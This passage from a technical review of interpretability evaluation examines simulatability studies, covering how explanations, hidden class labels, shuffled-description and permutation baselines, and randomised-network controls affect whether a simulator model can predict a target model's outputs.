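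The volunteers' notes suggest why only some explanations helped. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that the follow-up also involved, but a persuasive, irrelevant detail could mislead them. One volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, expecting GPT-4 to judge police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

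### Gains from being more willing to guess

When language models acted as the simulator, the average gain was much larger, about 31 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 with GPT-4.1. The volunteers always had to choose yes or no, however, while the language models could say that they were unable to guess. Hong and Roth counted each of those responses as wrong. The results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, on follow-ups written by GPT-4, show how much this mattered:

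| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with | GPT-4.1, without | GPT-4.1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |

With explanations, the two simulators reached almost the same overall accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 33.1 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14.9 for GPT-4.1, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to guess so often without them. Replacing every refusal with a coin toss would raise the baselines to about 69% and 78% and shrink the gains to about 16 and 7 points. The simulators would probably have done better than chance if forced to answer, which would have reduced the gains further.

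Accuracy on the questions the simulators attempted rose by only 4 and 2 points. This may understate how much the explanations helped, because with an explanation the simulators attempted many follow-ups they had refused before, and those were probably harder. An evaluation can avoid this problem by requiring a prediction on every item or asking for a probability.

When the follow-up contained an added fact, GPT-4.1 guessed rather than declined more than 95% of the time in both phases, and GPT-4's explanations improved GPT-4.1's accuracy very little. Chain-of-thought explanations raised it from 82.2% to 83.2%, and post-hoc explanations from 80.1% to 81.9%. Hong and Roth attribute the small gains on this set to high baselines that left little room for improvement. But the chain-of-thought baseline left room for a gain of almost 18 points, and the explanations raised accuracy by one point, a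 normalised gain of about 6%.

The averages of 31 and 15 points are also approximate because a few rows of the published results are inconsistent. In those rows, overall accuracy is higher than the share of questions on which the simulator guessed, which is impossible when every refusal counts as wrong. The rows quoted here don't have this problem.

### Large gains over an unpublished baseline

The same two researchers used the two-phase design again in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, this time with questions that have more than two possible answers. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some questions the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw the target's answer to the first question and had to predict its answer to the second. Exact match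 requires the prediction to match the target's answer, ignoring minor formatting differences, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

The targets were three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides the two kinds of self-explanation, the researchers tested statements that name the part of the passage that most influenced the target's first answer. They found the influential parts by altering the passage and measuring how the output changed. The gains for Llama-3-8B, in points, were:

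| Explanation | Gain in exact match | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| That sentence and its most influential token | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The paper reports only gains, not the scores behind them, but its counts of changed predictions loosely limit what the baseline could be. Chains of thought fixed 332 of the 1,204 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong, so without an explanation at least 43 were right and at least 332 were wrong. The baseline could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 72%, and the normalised gain from 25% to 87%.

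It is also unclear whether the baseline prompt included the passage. In the paper's formal description, the simulator receives the passage in both phases, but the printed prompt has no place for it. In one example, the target is asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator answered 1890. When given the target's chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, the simulator correctly predicted that the target would give no answer. It probably would not have answered 1890 if it had seen the passage. If the passage was missing, any explanation that quoted or summarised it gave the simulator facts that the baseline lacked, even if it didn't describe how the target works.

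An appendix compares the most influential sentence with sentences chosen at random from the passage. Random sentences raised exact match by 4.5 points on average, so about a quarter of the most influential sentence's 16.9-point gain might have come from any sentence. The other 12.4 points depended on which sentence was chosen.

The researchers also gave the simulator one model's chain of thought while it predicted another model's answers. When the simulator predicted Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning raised exact match by 24.0 points, Qwen's by 22.8 and Mistral's by 19.0. Across the three targets, another model's reasoning produced between 79% and 98% of the gain from the target's own. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. The gain over an empty prompt includes both parts.

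Changing the simulator affected some results far more than others. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's chains of thought was still 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9.

### Training a simulator with and without explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also tests whether a simulator can learn from explanations during training. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate the target's answers, and a second to reproduce both the answers and the explanations. At test time, both copies received the passage and the new question, but not the target's explanation. The first copy is a trained version of the no-description baseline, and the difference between the two copies' scores is the gain from learning the explanations.

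Training on chains of thought raised exact match by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, while training on post-hoc explanations raised it by 0.5 and 4.3. Training on statements about influential sentences and tokens changed the scores for these two targets by between −1.0 and 0.1 points. The same influential sentences had raised GPT-5-mini's exact match by 16.9 points for Llama and 9.9 for Mistral when they were in the prompt. They may have helped GPT-5-mini mainly by giving it part of the passage to read, which the trained copies already had in full. Such statements may also be useful in a prompt but hard for a small model to learn from.

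### How much of each score the baseline had reached

The table below compares each score with its baseline. Lower divergence is better, so the ALMANACS rows show how much the best of the four methods and the control each improve on always guessing the target's average answer. The rows for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 use GPT-4's chains of thought.

| Study and condition | With explanation | Baseline | Gain | Baseline as share of score |
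|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, StrategyQA | 77–84% | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mills and colleagues, flan-alpaca | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | About 83% |
| Mills and colleagues, vicuna | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | About 100% |
| Hong and Roth, volunteers | 63.4% | 61.4% | 2.0 | 97% |
| Hong and Roth, GPT-4.1, added fact | 83.2% | 82.2% | 1.0 | 99% |
| Hong and Roth, GPT-4.1, written by GPT-4 | 80.9% | 66.0% | 14.9 | 82% |
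| Hong and Roth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, written by GPT-4 | 80.7% | 47.6% | 33.1 | 59% |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Llama, chain of thought | Not published | Not published | 24.0 | Unknown |

The percentages in the last column include what a simulator could get by chance. Coin tosses would have earned the volunteers 50%, which is 79% of their final score. Counting only accuracy above 50%, they had reached 11.4 of their 13.4 points, or 85%, before they saw an explanation. The 59% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is low because its refusals pulled its baseline below chance. If coin tosses replaced the refusals, its baseline would be about 82% of its score with explanations, and GPT-4.1's would be about 91%.

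## Do simulators solve the task themselves, and does hiding the labels stop them?

To measure how often simulators report their own answers, researchers need a task with correct answers and a target that often gets them wrong, because its wrong answers distinguish it from other competent models. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for explanations of text classifiers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché and mostly new co-authors, 2026) repeated the experiments and criticised the method.

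### The learning and prediction phases

Each target reads a short text and assigns it to a class. On the BIOS dataset, it names a person's occupation from part of their biography, and on IMDB, it decides whether a film review is positive. ConSim explains the target in terms of concepts, which are directions found by decomposing the target's internal activations just before its final decision. Methods for finding these directions include sparse autoencoders and older statistical methods, such as singular value decomposition (SVD). ConSim labels each concept with the words that activate it most strongly and calculates how far the concept pushes the target towards or away from each class.

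In a sample prompt for BIOS, one concept that supports "dentist" has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which any simulator would have predicted. Another such concept has "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Few simulators would predict that this classifier leans towards "dentist" when a biography contains Indian names and places, so this concept could be informative.

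The simulator first reads the task and the class names. In the learning phase it reads 20 texts with the target's predictions, and in the prediction phase it predicts the target's output on 20 new texts. Explanations may accompany the task or the learning examples but never the new texts, where they would give the answers away. The replication also tested attributions, which say how much each word of a learning example contributed to the prediction, and rationales, which are reasons for the prediction written by a language model. These are the prompt types, under the names that the replication uses:

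| Prompt | Learning examples | Explanation | Matching baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | None | – |
| B2 | Yes | None | – |
| C1 | No | Concepts for each class | B1 |
| C2 | Yes | Concepts for each class | B2 |
| C3 | Yes | Concepts for each class and each example | B2 |
| A | Yes | Attributions for each example | B2 |
| R | Yes | A rationale for each example | B2 |

The main simulator in the original study was GPT-4o-mini. When it was given the real class names, Poché and colleagues could not distinguish its scores with and without explanations. They already suspected that it was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts.

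The replication used four open models as simulators, on six datasets with one target each. For BIOS and GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, the researchers used sets of three classes that the target tends to confuse. The table shows whether each explanation raised or lowered the score by a statistically significant amount:

| Simulator | C1 | C2 | C3 | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
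| Qwen-3.5-9B | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised | Unclear |
| Gemma-4-12B | Raised | Unclear | Raised | Unclear | Unclear |
| Phi-4 | Raised | Raised | Raised | Unclear | Unclear |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unclear | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered |

For the first three simulators, concepts generally added one to three points. These small gains fit what Poché and colleagues call the shortcut hypothesis, that simulators rely mostly on their priors about the task.

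### How much solving the task is worth

The researchers chose the texts so that the target had classified half of them correctly and half wrongly. Let *g* be the share of the target's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Then

score = (*g* + *e*) / 2

A simulator that always gives the correct label scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator that matches all of the target's correct outputs must also reproduce 40% of the target's errors, and one that matches 90% of the correct outputs must reproduce 50% of the errors.

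Mistakes unrelated to the target's would not produce such a score. Suppose there are three classes, and the simulator gives the correct label with probability *h* whether or not the target is right, and otherwise picks one of the two wrong classes at random. When the target is wrong, the simulator picks the same wrong class with probability (1 − *h*)/2. Its score is then 0.25 + 0.25*h*, which is never more than 0.5. With two classes, the score is exactly 0.5 for any *h*. A score well above 0.5 therefore means the simulator tends to make the same mistakes as the target on the same texts.

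With B1, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets without having seen any of the target's outputs.

On IMDB, by contrast, every simulator agreed with the dataset's labels on more than 90% of the reviews with B1. Across all the prompt types, the simulators matched the target on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, which is about chance. They were solving the task themselves, and neither the learning examples nor the explanations led them to predict the target's errors instead.

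### Why a simulator repeats the target's errors

Some texts mislead almost any reader. A surgeon's biography that mentions a hospital and a medical school but no operations will lead most models to answer "physician". The agreement between wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured on one leaderboard also appears on a second, where most questions have ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was especially tempting. These figures are for agreement between language models, and some of the replication's targets are small classifiers trained for a single task, but tempting wrong answers could still mislead both.

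In other cases the dataset's label is wrong and the target is right. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had experts check labels in samples from four factual-consistency datasets and found that 6% to 21% were wrong (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*). None of these datasets is in ConSim, but a similar problem there would have a large effect, because choosing texts that the target "got wrong" also selects texts with wrong labels. Suppose a target agrees with the labels on 90% of texts, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the target answers all of those texts correctly. Half of its apparent errors are then correct answers. In a test set balanced as in ConSim, a quarter of the texts would have wrong labels, and a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.75 without predicting any of the target's real mistakes.

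A comment may have no single correct emotion label. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) found in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that emotion categories overlap systematically for annotators, including in GoEmotions. If the target calls a comment "annoyance" and the dataset says "anger", the simulator may agree with the target because both readings are reasonable.

A simulator that follows the dataset's labels therefore scores 0.5, and one that understands the texts better than the annotators did could score higher. Either way, a B1 score of 0.7 shows that the simulator can reach 0.7 without any information about the target.

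### Do explanations change the predictions?

If simulators mostly rely on what they already know, changing the prompt should change few predictions. In the replication, any two prompt types, including B1, led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, averaged over simulators and datasets. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured something similar in ordinary classification. With eight correctly labelled examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer as with none on 81.5% of IMDB reviews and 70.0% of items from AG News, which the replication also used.

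Explanations could still have an effect despite agreement of this size. On a two-class task, a prompt that changed 15% of the predictions and raised the score by 2 points would have corrected 8.5% of all predictions and made 6.5% wrong. The small average gains could therefore hide a larger number of changes that mostly cancel out. Explanations clearly affected Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores fell when they accompanied the learning examples. Poché and colleagues suggest that this model may be too weak a simulator, since it also agreed less with the targets in general.

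The comparison also included concepts of very different quality. For the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" includes "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The corresponding SVD concept is about scholarship and professors, and in the prompt it counts against "dentist". Qwen-3.5-9B had the same average score, 0.712, with both methods.

This result could mean that the simulator ignored the concepts, or that the apt concept was redundant. Simulators already associate dentists' biographies with teeth, so that concept may add as little as the loan-screening description "approves applicants who look able to repay". The academic concept might even be more informative, because the prompt also says that it supports "physician", which could reveal that the classifier mistakes professors for physicians. This is also a selected example. Across all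 the datasets, the sparse autoencoder beat each of the other methods by 1.3 to 1.8 points, a small but statistically significant difference.

Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to separate anger from annoyance and neutral comments, or admiration from approval and caring. Poché and colleagues take this as support for the shortcut hypothesis, since simulators have more use for an explanation when they cannot easily answer without one. Explanations would also help more here without any shortcut, because the baseline was lower on these classes and left more room for improvement.

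The instructions may be part of the reason simulators solve the task themselves. The sample prompt in the original study begins by telling the simulator that it is a classifier and must predict the class of each text, and it presents the target's predictions as labels. In the replication, the researchers therefore tried a prompt that asks the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree", and scores generally went down.

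Imitating errors may be harder than avoiding them. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) tested how well language models predict students' wrong answers to maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B predicted about 41% of the wrong answers correctly, and was better at solving the problems. A simulator that predicts that the target will make mistakes, but can't predict where, may depart from the obvious answer on the wrong texts.

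Poché and colleagues say their observations do not establish that explanations go unused. The explanations may have contained little that the simulators didn't already know, or the simulators may have failed to use what was there. Only a test with an explanation known to be informative could distinguish the two. The researchers consider a shared weakness in the test more plausible than separate failures of concepts, attributions and rationales, because all three produced the same pattern.

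### Replacing the class names with Class_0 and Class_1

To block this shortcut, the researchers in the original study replaced the class names with meaningless labels in half of the prompt types, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". A simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to infer which label means "surgeon" from the learning examples and the explanations. Given only the task and the meaningless labels, it should do no better than chance.

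On this version, GPT-4o-mini scored clearly higher when it had explanations. Qwen-3.5-9B showed the same contrast in the replication, where the concept methods also differed far more than they had with real class names. The fix seemed to make the simulators use the explanations, and it let researchers rank the methods.

But explanations can help on this version just by showing what the labels mean. Suppose the analyst in the loan example replaces "yes" and "no" with Class_1 and Class_0 and shows no past decisions. Without a description, the simulator has to guess which label means approval. It would match 156 of the 200 applications if it guessed right and 44 if it guessed wrong, an average of 50%. If the analyst adds "Applicants in Class_1 look able to repay", the simulator can identify the approval label and again matches 156, or 78%. That sentence raises the score by 28 points, though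 it added almost nothing when the simulator could read the real labels.

In ConSim, the simulator could in principle learn the labels from the examples, but this is difficult because the researchers chose examples of which the target had misclassified about half. On a two-class task such as IMDB, positive reviews appear under Class_0 about as often as under Class_1. The simulator would have to infer that the target classified clear-cut reviews correctly more often. This may be especially hard for small models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), replacing meaningful labels with unrelated words hurt the performance of small models more than that of large ones.

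### A description that only translates the labels

To test whether explanations were gaining points in this way, Poché and colleagues added a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each "concept" is just the name of a class. When the real class names are visible, the simulator learns only that predictions of "surgeon" depend on the concept "surgeon", which is useless. When the names are hidden, it learns that Class_0 depends on "surgeon", which reveals what the label means but not how the target decides or where it makes mistakes.

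With the class names visible, classes-as-concepts scored within 0.2 points of the prompts without explanations, and the difference was not significant. With the names hidden, it scored highest, beating the prompts without explanations by 13.8 points and the sparse autoencoder, the best real concept method, by 2.2.

By subtraction, the sparse autoencoder gained about 11.6 points over no explanation when the names were hidden. When the names were visible, all methods scored within about 2 points of each other. Most of the 11.6 points therefore probably came from the simulator working out the labels, although some concepts may help more when the simulator has less other information. The best method scored lower than classes-as-concepts.

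In this kind of leakage, the explanation reveals what a label means, which helps the simulator on every item with that label. Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability corrects for a different kind, where an explanation reveals the output on a single item. Poché and colleagues point out that removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as well as "dentist" does. Good explanations should not avoid such words either, since a true account of how a classifier recognises dentists will probably mention teeth. An analyst who hides the labels should instead tell the baseline what they mean and count only what the description adds to that.

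### Recommendations and limits

Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind whenever the labels are hidden. Such baselines can be inexpensive, since the GPT-4o-mini experiments in the original study covered more than 23,000 settings for about $7.

They also recommend over-sampling the target's errors, because a test made up mostly of correct outputs rewards a simulator for solving the task. But the score on a balanced test doesn't estimate how well the simulator would predict the target on ordinary inputs. Suppose the target is right 95% of the time, and a description helps the simulator predict 50% of the target's errors instead of 30%, but reduces the share of correct outputs it predicts from 95% to 90%. The score on a balanced test rises from 62.5% to 70%, while the score on ordinary inputs falls from about 92% to 88%. Reporting results for errors and correct outputs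 separately avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the score for any mix of the two. Over-sampling errors also requires tasks with correct answers, so it can't be applied to moral dilemmas or to the questions Mills and colleagues used, which were chosen for having no correct answer.

The other recommendations are to use several simulators and report each one's results, repeat the test on enough selections of texts, report effect sizes as well as significance, and choose new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot easily solve from what they already know. Poché and colleagues also advise using better language models as simulators. A better model may make more use of an explanation, but it probably also has a higher baseline.

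The replication's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models or models that reason may behave differently. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, had shown the same lack of benefit with real class names, but it is also older and relatively small. The tasks were also familiar, and Poché and colleagues say that the simulators had surely seen them in training or knew enough to solve them. The shortcut is easiest on tasks like these. A simulator's own knowledge would help it much less with a classifier that has an unusual policy or was trained on categories a company invented.

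## What does a shuffled description show that an empty prompt does not?

Removing a description takes away information about the target, but it also shortens the prompt and removes a passage that might affect the simulator's answers regardless of its content. In Hong and Roth's study, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed much more often when it was given an explanation. An explanation of another model's answers might have had the same effect, and a comparison with an empty prompt cannot rule this out.

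The shuffled-description baseline tests for such effects by giving the simulator a description of another target. This keeps the prompt's format and instructions the same and removes mainly the match between description and target. Researchers use the same control for single neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* pairs descriptions with random neurons as a baseline, and *CoSy* (2024), a framework for scoring neuron descriptions, checks that random descriptions score lower than true ones.

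### What any description does to the predictions

In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how mismatched explanations affect forecasts of experimental results, a task related to predicting a model's behaviour. The experiments changed how a classifier of molecules was trained. For each planned change, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro filled in a card explaining what the change should do. A forecaster then predicted the effect on the classifier's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones.

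The researchers ran 72 cases and collected two forecasts per case under each of three conditions. These are the results in thousandths of AUC:

| Forecaster | Card in the prompt | Difference between the two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The case's own | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Another case's | 4.1 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 7.0 | 18.2 |
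| DeepSeek V4 Flash | The case's own | 2.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Another case's | 2.9 | 20.1 |

The cards made V4 Pro's forecasts far more consistent, but a card from another case increased consistency nearly as much as the correct one, and neither made the forecasts noticeably more accurate. The added consistency was therefore not a sign that V4 Pro had understood the explanation.

With V4 Flash, the right card raised the error by 11% compared with an empty prompt. Another case's card raised it by almost as much, so the cause was probably something the cards had in common, such as their format or numerical predictions. With only the empty prompt for comparison, the increase would have looked like evidence that the explanations were misleading. In a later run with the same cases, every type of card again raised Flash's error, though only by 3% to 8%.

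### The permutation test

To compute a shuffled baseline and test whether the match matters, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Collect descriptions of *n* targets, all produced by the same procedure.
2. Run the simulator on every target with every description, and record each fidelity score in a table.
3. Average the scores of the true pairs.
4. Rearrange the descriptions so that no target keeps its own, and average the scores again. The mean over many such arrangements is the shuffled-description baseline.
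5. Count how many of all possible arrangements score at least as high as the true pairing. Their share is the p-value.

Let S(i, j) be the score when the simulator predicts target i with the description of target j. If an arrangement σ gives target i the description σ(i), then

score of σ = (1/n) × the sum, over all targets i, of S(i, σ(i))

The p-value is the chance that a random assignment of descriptions to targets would score at least as well as the true pairing. Each assignment uses every target and every description exactly once, so an easy target, or a description that helps equally with every target, raises all the scores by the same amount and cannot create a difference between the true pairing and the shuffled ones.

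Suppose the analyst in the loan example has descriptions of four other loan-screening models, B to E, as well as the bank's model, A. The simulator predicts each model's decisions with each description:

| Target | Description of A | Description of B | Description of C | Description of D | Description of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **84%** | 79% | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| B | 74% | **81%** | 77% | 73% | 76% |
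| C | 78% | 76% | **79%** | 80% | 74% |
| D | 72% | 75% | 78% | **83%** | 75% |
| E | 77% | 74% | 76% | 79% | **78%** |

The true pairs average 81.0%. The five descriptions can be arranged in 44 ways that leave none with its own target. These arrangements average 76.1%, 4.9 points lower, and the best of them reaches 78.0%. Of all 120 possible arrangements, the true pairing scores highest, ahead of the one that swaps only the descriptions of C and D, which scores 80.2%. The p-value is therefore 1/120, or 0.008, even though models C and E each scored slightly higher with D's description than with their own.

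The p-value has to count arrangements in which some descriptions stay in place, even though the baseline excludes those arrangements. Suppose that only model A's description helps. It raises A's score from 77% to 84%, while models B to E score 76% whichever description the simulator is given. The true pairing then averages 77.6%, and each of the 44 shuffles that move every description averages 76.2%. An analyst who counted only those 44 would report strong evidence. But a random arrangement gives A its own description one time in five, so 24 of the 120 possible arrangements average 77.6% and the correct p-value is 0.20.

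The number of targets limits how small the p-value can be. The minimum is 1/6 with three targets and 1/24 with four. With 20 targets there are more than 10¹⁸ arrangements, so the analyst would draw several thousand at random and add the true pairing to them. The p-value also applies only to the descriptions as a set. For the bank's model alone, the table shows only that its own description was the best of five, which would happen by luck one time in five. Reducing that chance to 5% would require descriptions of 19 other models.

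### Which descriptions to swap

If the analyst swapped the loan description for one of a chess program, the score would probably differ for uninteresting reasons. Swapping descriptions only within groups of similar targets keeps more of the prompt constant:

| Swap descriptions between | What stays constant | What a gap to the real description can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Any targets | The presence and format of a description | The task, length, leniency or particular rules |
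| Targets with the same task | Also the subject and vocabulary | Length, leniency or particular rules |
| Targets with the same task and descriptions of similar length | Also the amount of text | Leniency or particular rules |
| The same, with similar approval rates | Also how lenient the target is overall | Particular rules |

For explanations of single answers, researchers can also restrict swaps to models that gave the same answer. Each restriction leaves fewer arrangements to test against. Ten targets have over 3.6 million arrangements, but only 32 if researchers divide them into five pairs and swap within pairs.

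A group can also be too narrow. In the experiments on molecules, Ning and colleagues swapped cards between two cases that had the same prediction task, amount of training data and planned change, and differed only in their random seed. In 27 of the 36 pairs, the change moved both cases' results in the same direction. The median difference between the two results was 0.014 AUC, smaller than the forecaster's usual error of about 0.020. A card that was right about one case would often have been nearly right about the other, so the swap could hardly have shown that an explanation was good even if it was.

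Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, show why it can matter to group targets by ability. They had a language model summarise another model's strengths and weaknesses on a topic. A second language model then had to match the summaries of two models to those models' answers on a three-question quiz. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test covered nine models, with 8,640 trials per topic.

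On seven topics from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the matches were correct 62% to 75% of the time. But a rule that assigned the better quiz result to the model with the better overall record came within three percentage points on every topic, so the summaries may have helped mostly by showing which model was stronger. On two topics from a set of questions about AI risk, the summaries did much better than the rule, with 74% and 80% of matches correct compared with 56% and 60%.

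A few sample answers from each model worked even better on the risk topics, at 90% and 95%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because some models have recognisable habits of phrasing. When they removed the models' reasoning and left only the final choices, the summaries did better than the samples. A shuffled test has the same weakness whenever the outputs are free text, because a description of a model's style can identify the model without covering its decisions.

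### Reading the shuffled score beside the other two

For the bank's model, the simulator scores 84% with the real description, 77% with shuffled descriptions and 78% in the prior-only baseline. The real description's lead over the shuffled ones is 7 points, but 1 of those points comes from wrong descriptions lowering the score below the prior-only baseline. If the auditor would otherwise have no description, the benefit is 6 points.

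Wrong descriptions can do much more harm than this. To test whether forecasters can use explanations at all, Ning and colleagues built 40 tasks around one planned change, adding quadratic features to a classifier. The change raised accuracy by 11.4 points on average when the underlying relationship was nonlinear and lowered it by 1.1 points when it was linear. The forecaster's average error was 6.4 points without a note, 3.8 with a note that correctly described the relationship and 8.2 with a false one. The true note reduced error by 4.4 points compared with the false note, but by only 2.6 points compared with no note.

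The choice of baseline can decide whether a study reports a success. In another of their experiments, with 120 cases, the forecaster predicted how a planned change would affect a model's log-loss. Its average error was 0.191 with the right card, 0.227 with no card and 0.241 with a card about a different change. The right card's advantage was statistically significant over the wrong card but not over no card.

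If the shuffled score is higher than the prior-only score, even descriptions of other targets help the simulator. It may answer more carefully when it has any description, or the descriptions may contain information true of all the targets.

A shuffled score may be close to the real one because the descriptions are too vague to distinguish the targets, or because the targets behave so similarly that a precise description of one is true of the others. The simulator may also have received no information that distinguishes them. When Ning and colleagues repeated their experiment on 24 other datasets, an automatic step that turned free-text notes into cards left 78 of 144 cards empty. Both cards had content in only 13 of the 72 pairs, so most swaps could not test whether the explanations matched. When they later gave another forecaster the full notes, the right notes still had no detectable advantage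 over the wrong notes or no notes.

Comparing the targets' outputs helps to tell whether the descriptions are vague or the targets are similar. If two loan models agree on 190 of 200 applications, a simulator that predicted one of them perfectly would score 95% on the other. The analyst can then score the simulator only on the 10 applications where the models disagree. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the prompts are otherwise identical, a simulator without a description matches exactly one of the two models on each of these applications, so it averages 50% over both, however much it knows about lending. A score clearly above 50% with the real descriptions must come from the descriptions. A score near 50% means that the descriptions don't distinguish the models or that the simulator can't use them.

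### Randomising the target

A different control runs the whole procedure, including writing new descriptions, on a target with random behaviour. If the scores stay high, the scores for the original target are poor evidence that the procedure has found anything that target learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a forerunner of this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either throughout or one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that hardly changes hardly depends on what the network has learned, so it is little use for finding the network's faults. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test that retrains the classifier on shuffled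 labels. It lists guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

Later studies questioned how much failing the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising only the upper layers leaves some of the network's activity almost unchanged, so a good map should stay partly the same. It also points out that a method can do better on the test just by adding noise.

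An analyst who has only a model's outputs can shuffle those. In the loan example, the analyst randomly reassigns the bank model's decisions among the applicants, generates a new description from the shuffled decisions and scores it on held-out applicants. Nothing about an applicant now predicts the decision. Since 62% of the decisions are approvals, the simulator's best average score is 62%, which it gets by approving everyone. A clearly higher score would mean that the simulator was getting the answers in some other way.

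### Descriptions of features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. They used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the **trained** model
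- a **re-randomised** model, with every set of weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance
- a re-randomised model that kept its trained **embeddings**, the vectors that represent tokens
- the model at **step 0**, before any training
- a **control**, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature and then used it to make predictions in the fuzzing test described earlier. The score was AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

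The scores of the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Earlier work on one-layer models had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

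A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and many of its features respond to a single token. One feature in a re-randomised model responded to "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Another responded to "tasks", and its description mentioned jobs and responsibilities. Features like these are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. Some features of the trained model responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions, while in the random versions, features that responded to more tokens tended to score worse.

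Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder's features reflect learned computation. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

A shuffled-description test would probably not have revealed this problem. The description about size fits the feature that responds to "small" and would fit the one that responds to "tasks" poorly, so the true pairing would score well above the shuffled one. Shuffling tests whether a description belongs to its target. These descriptions do belong to their targets, even though the network has learned nothing.

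Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction of the model's activations. In one version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and, for each one, judged which of 100 passages activated it, when half of them did. Its accuracy averaged 88%, compared with 90% for features from an ordinary autoencoder.

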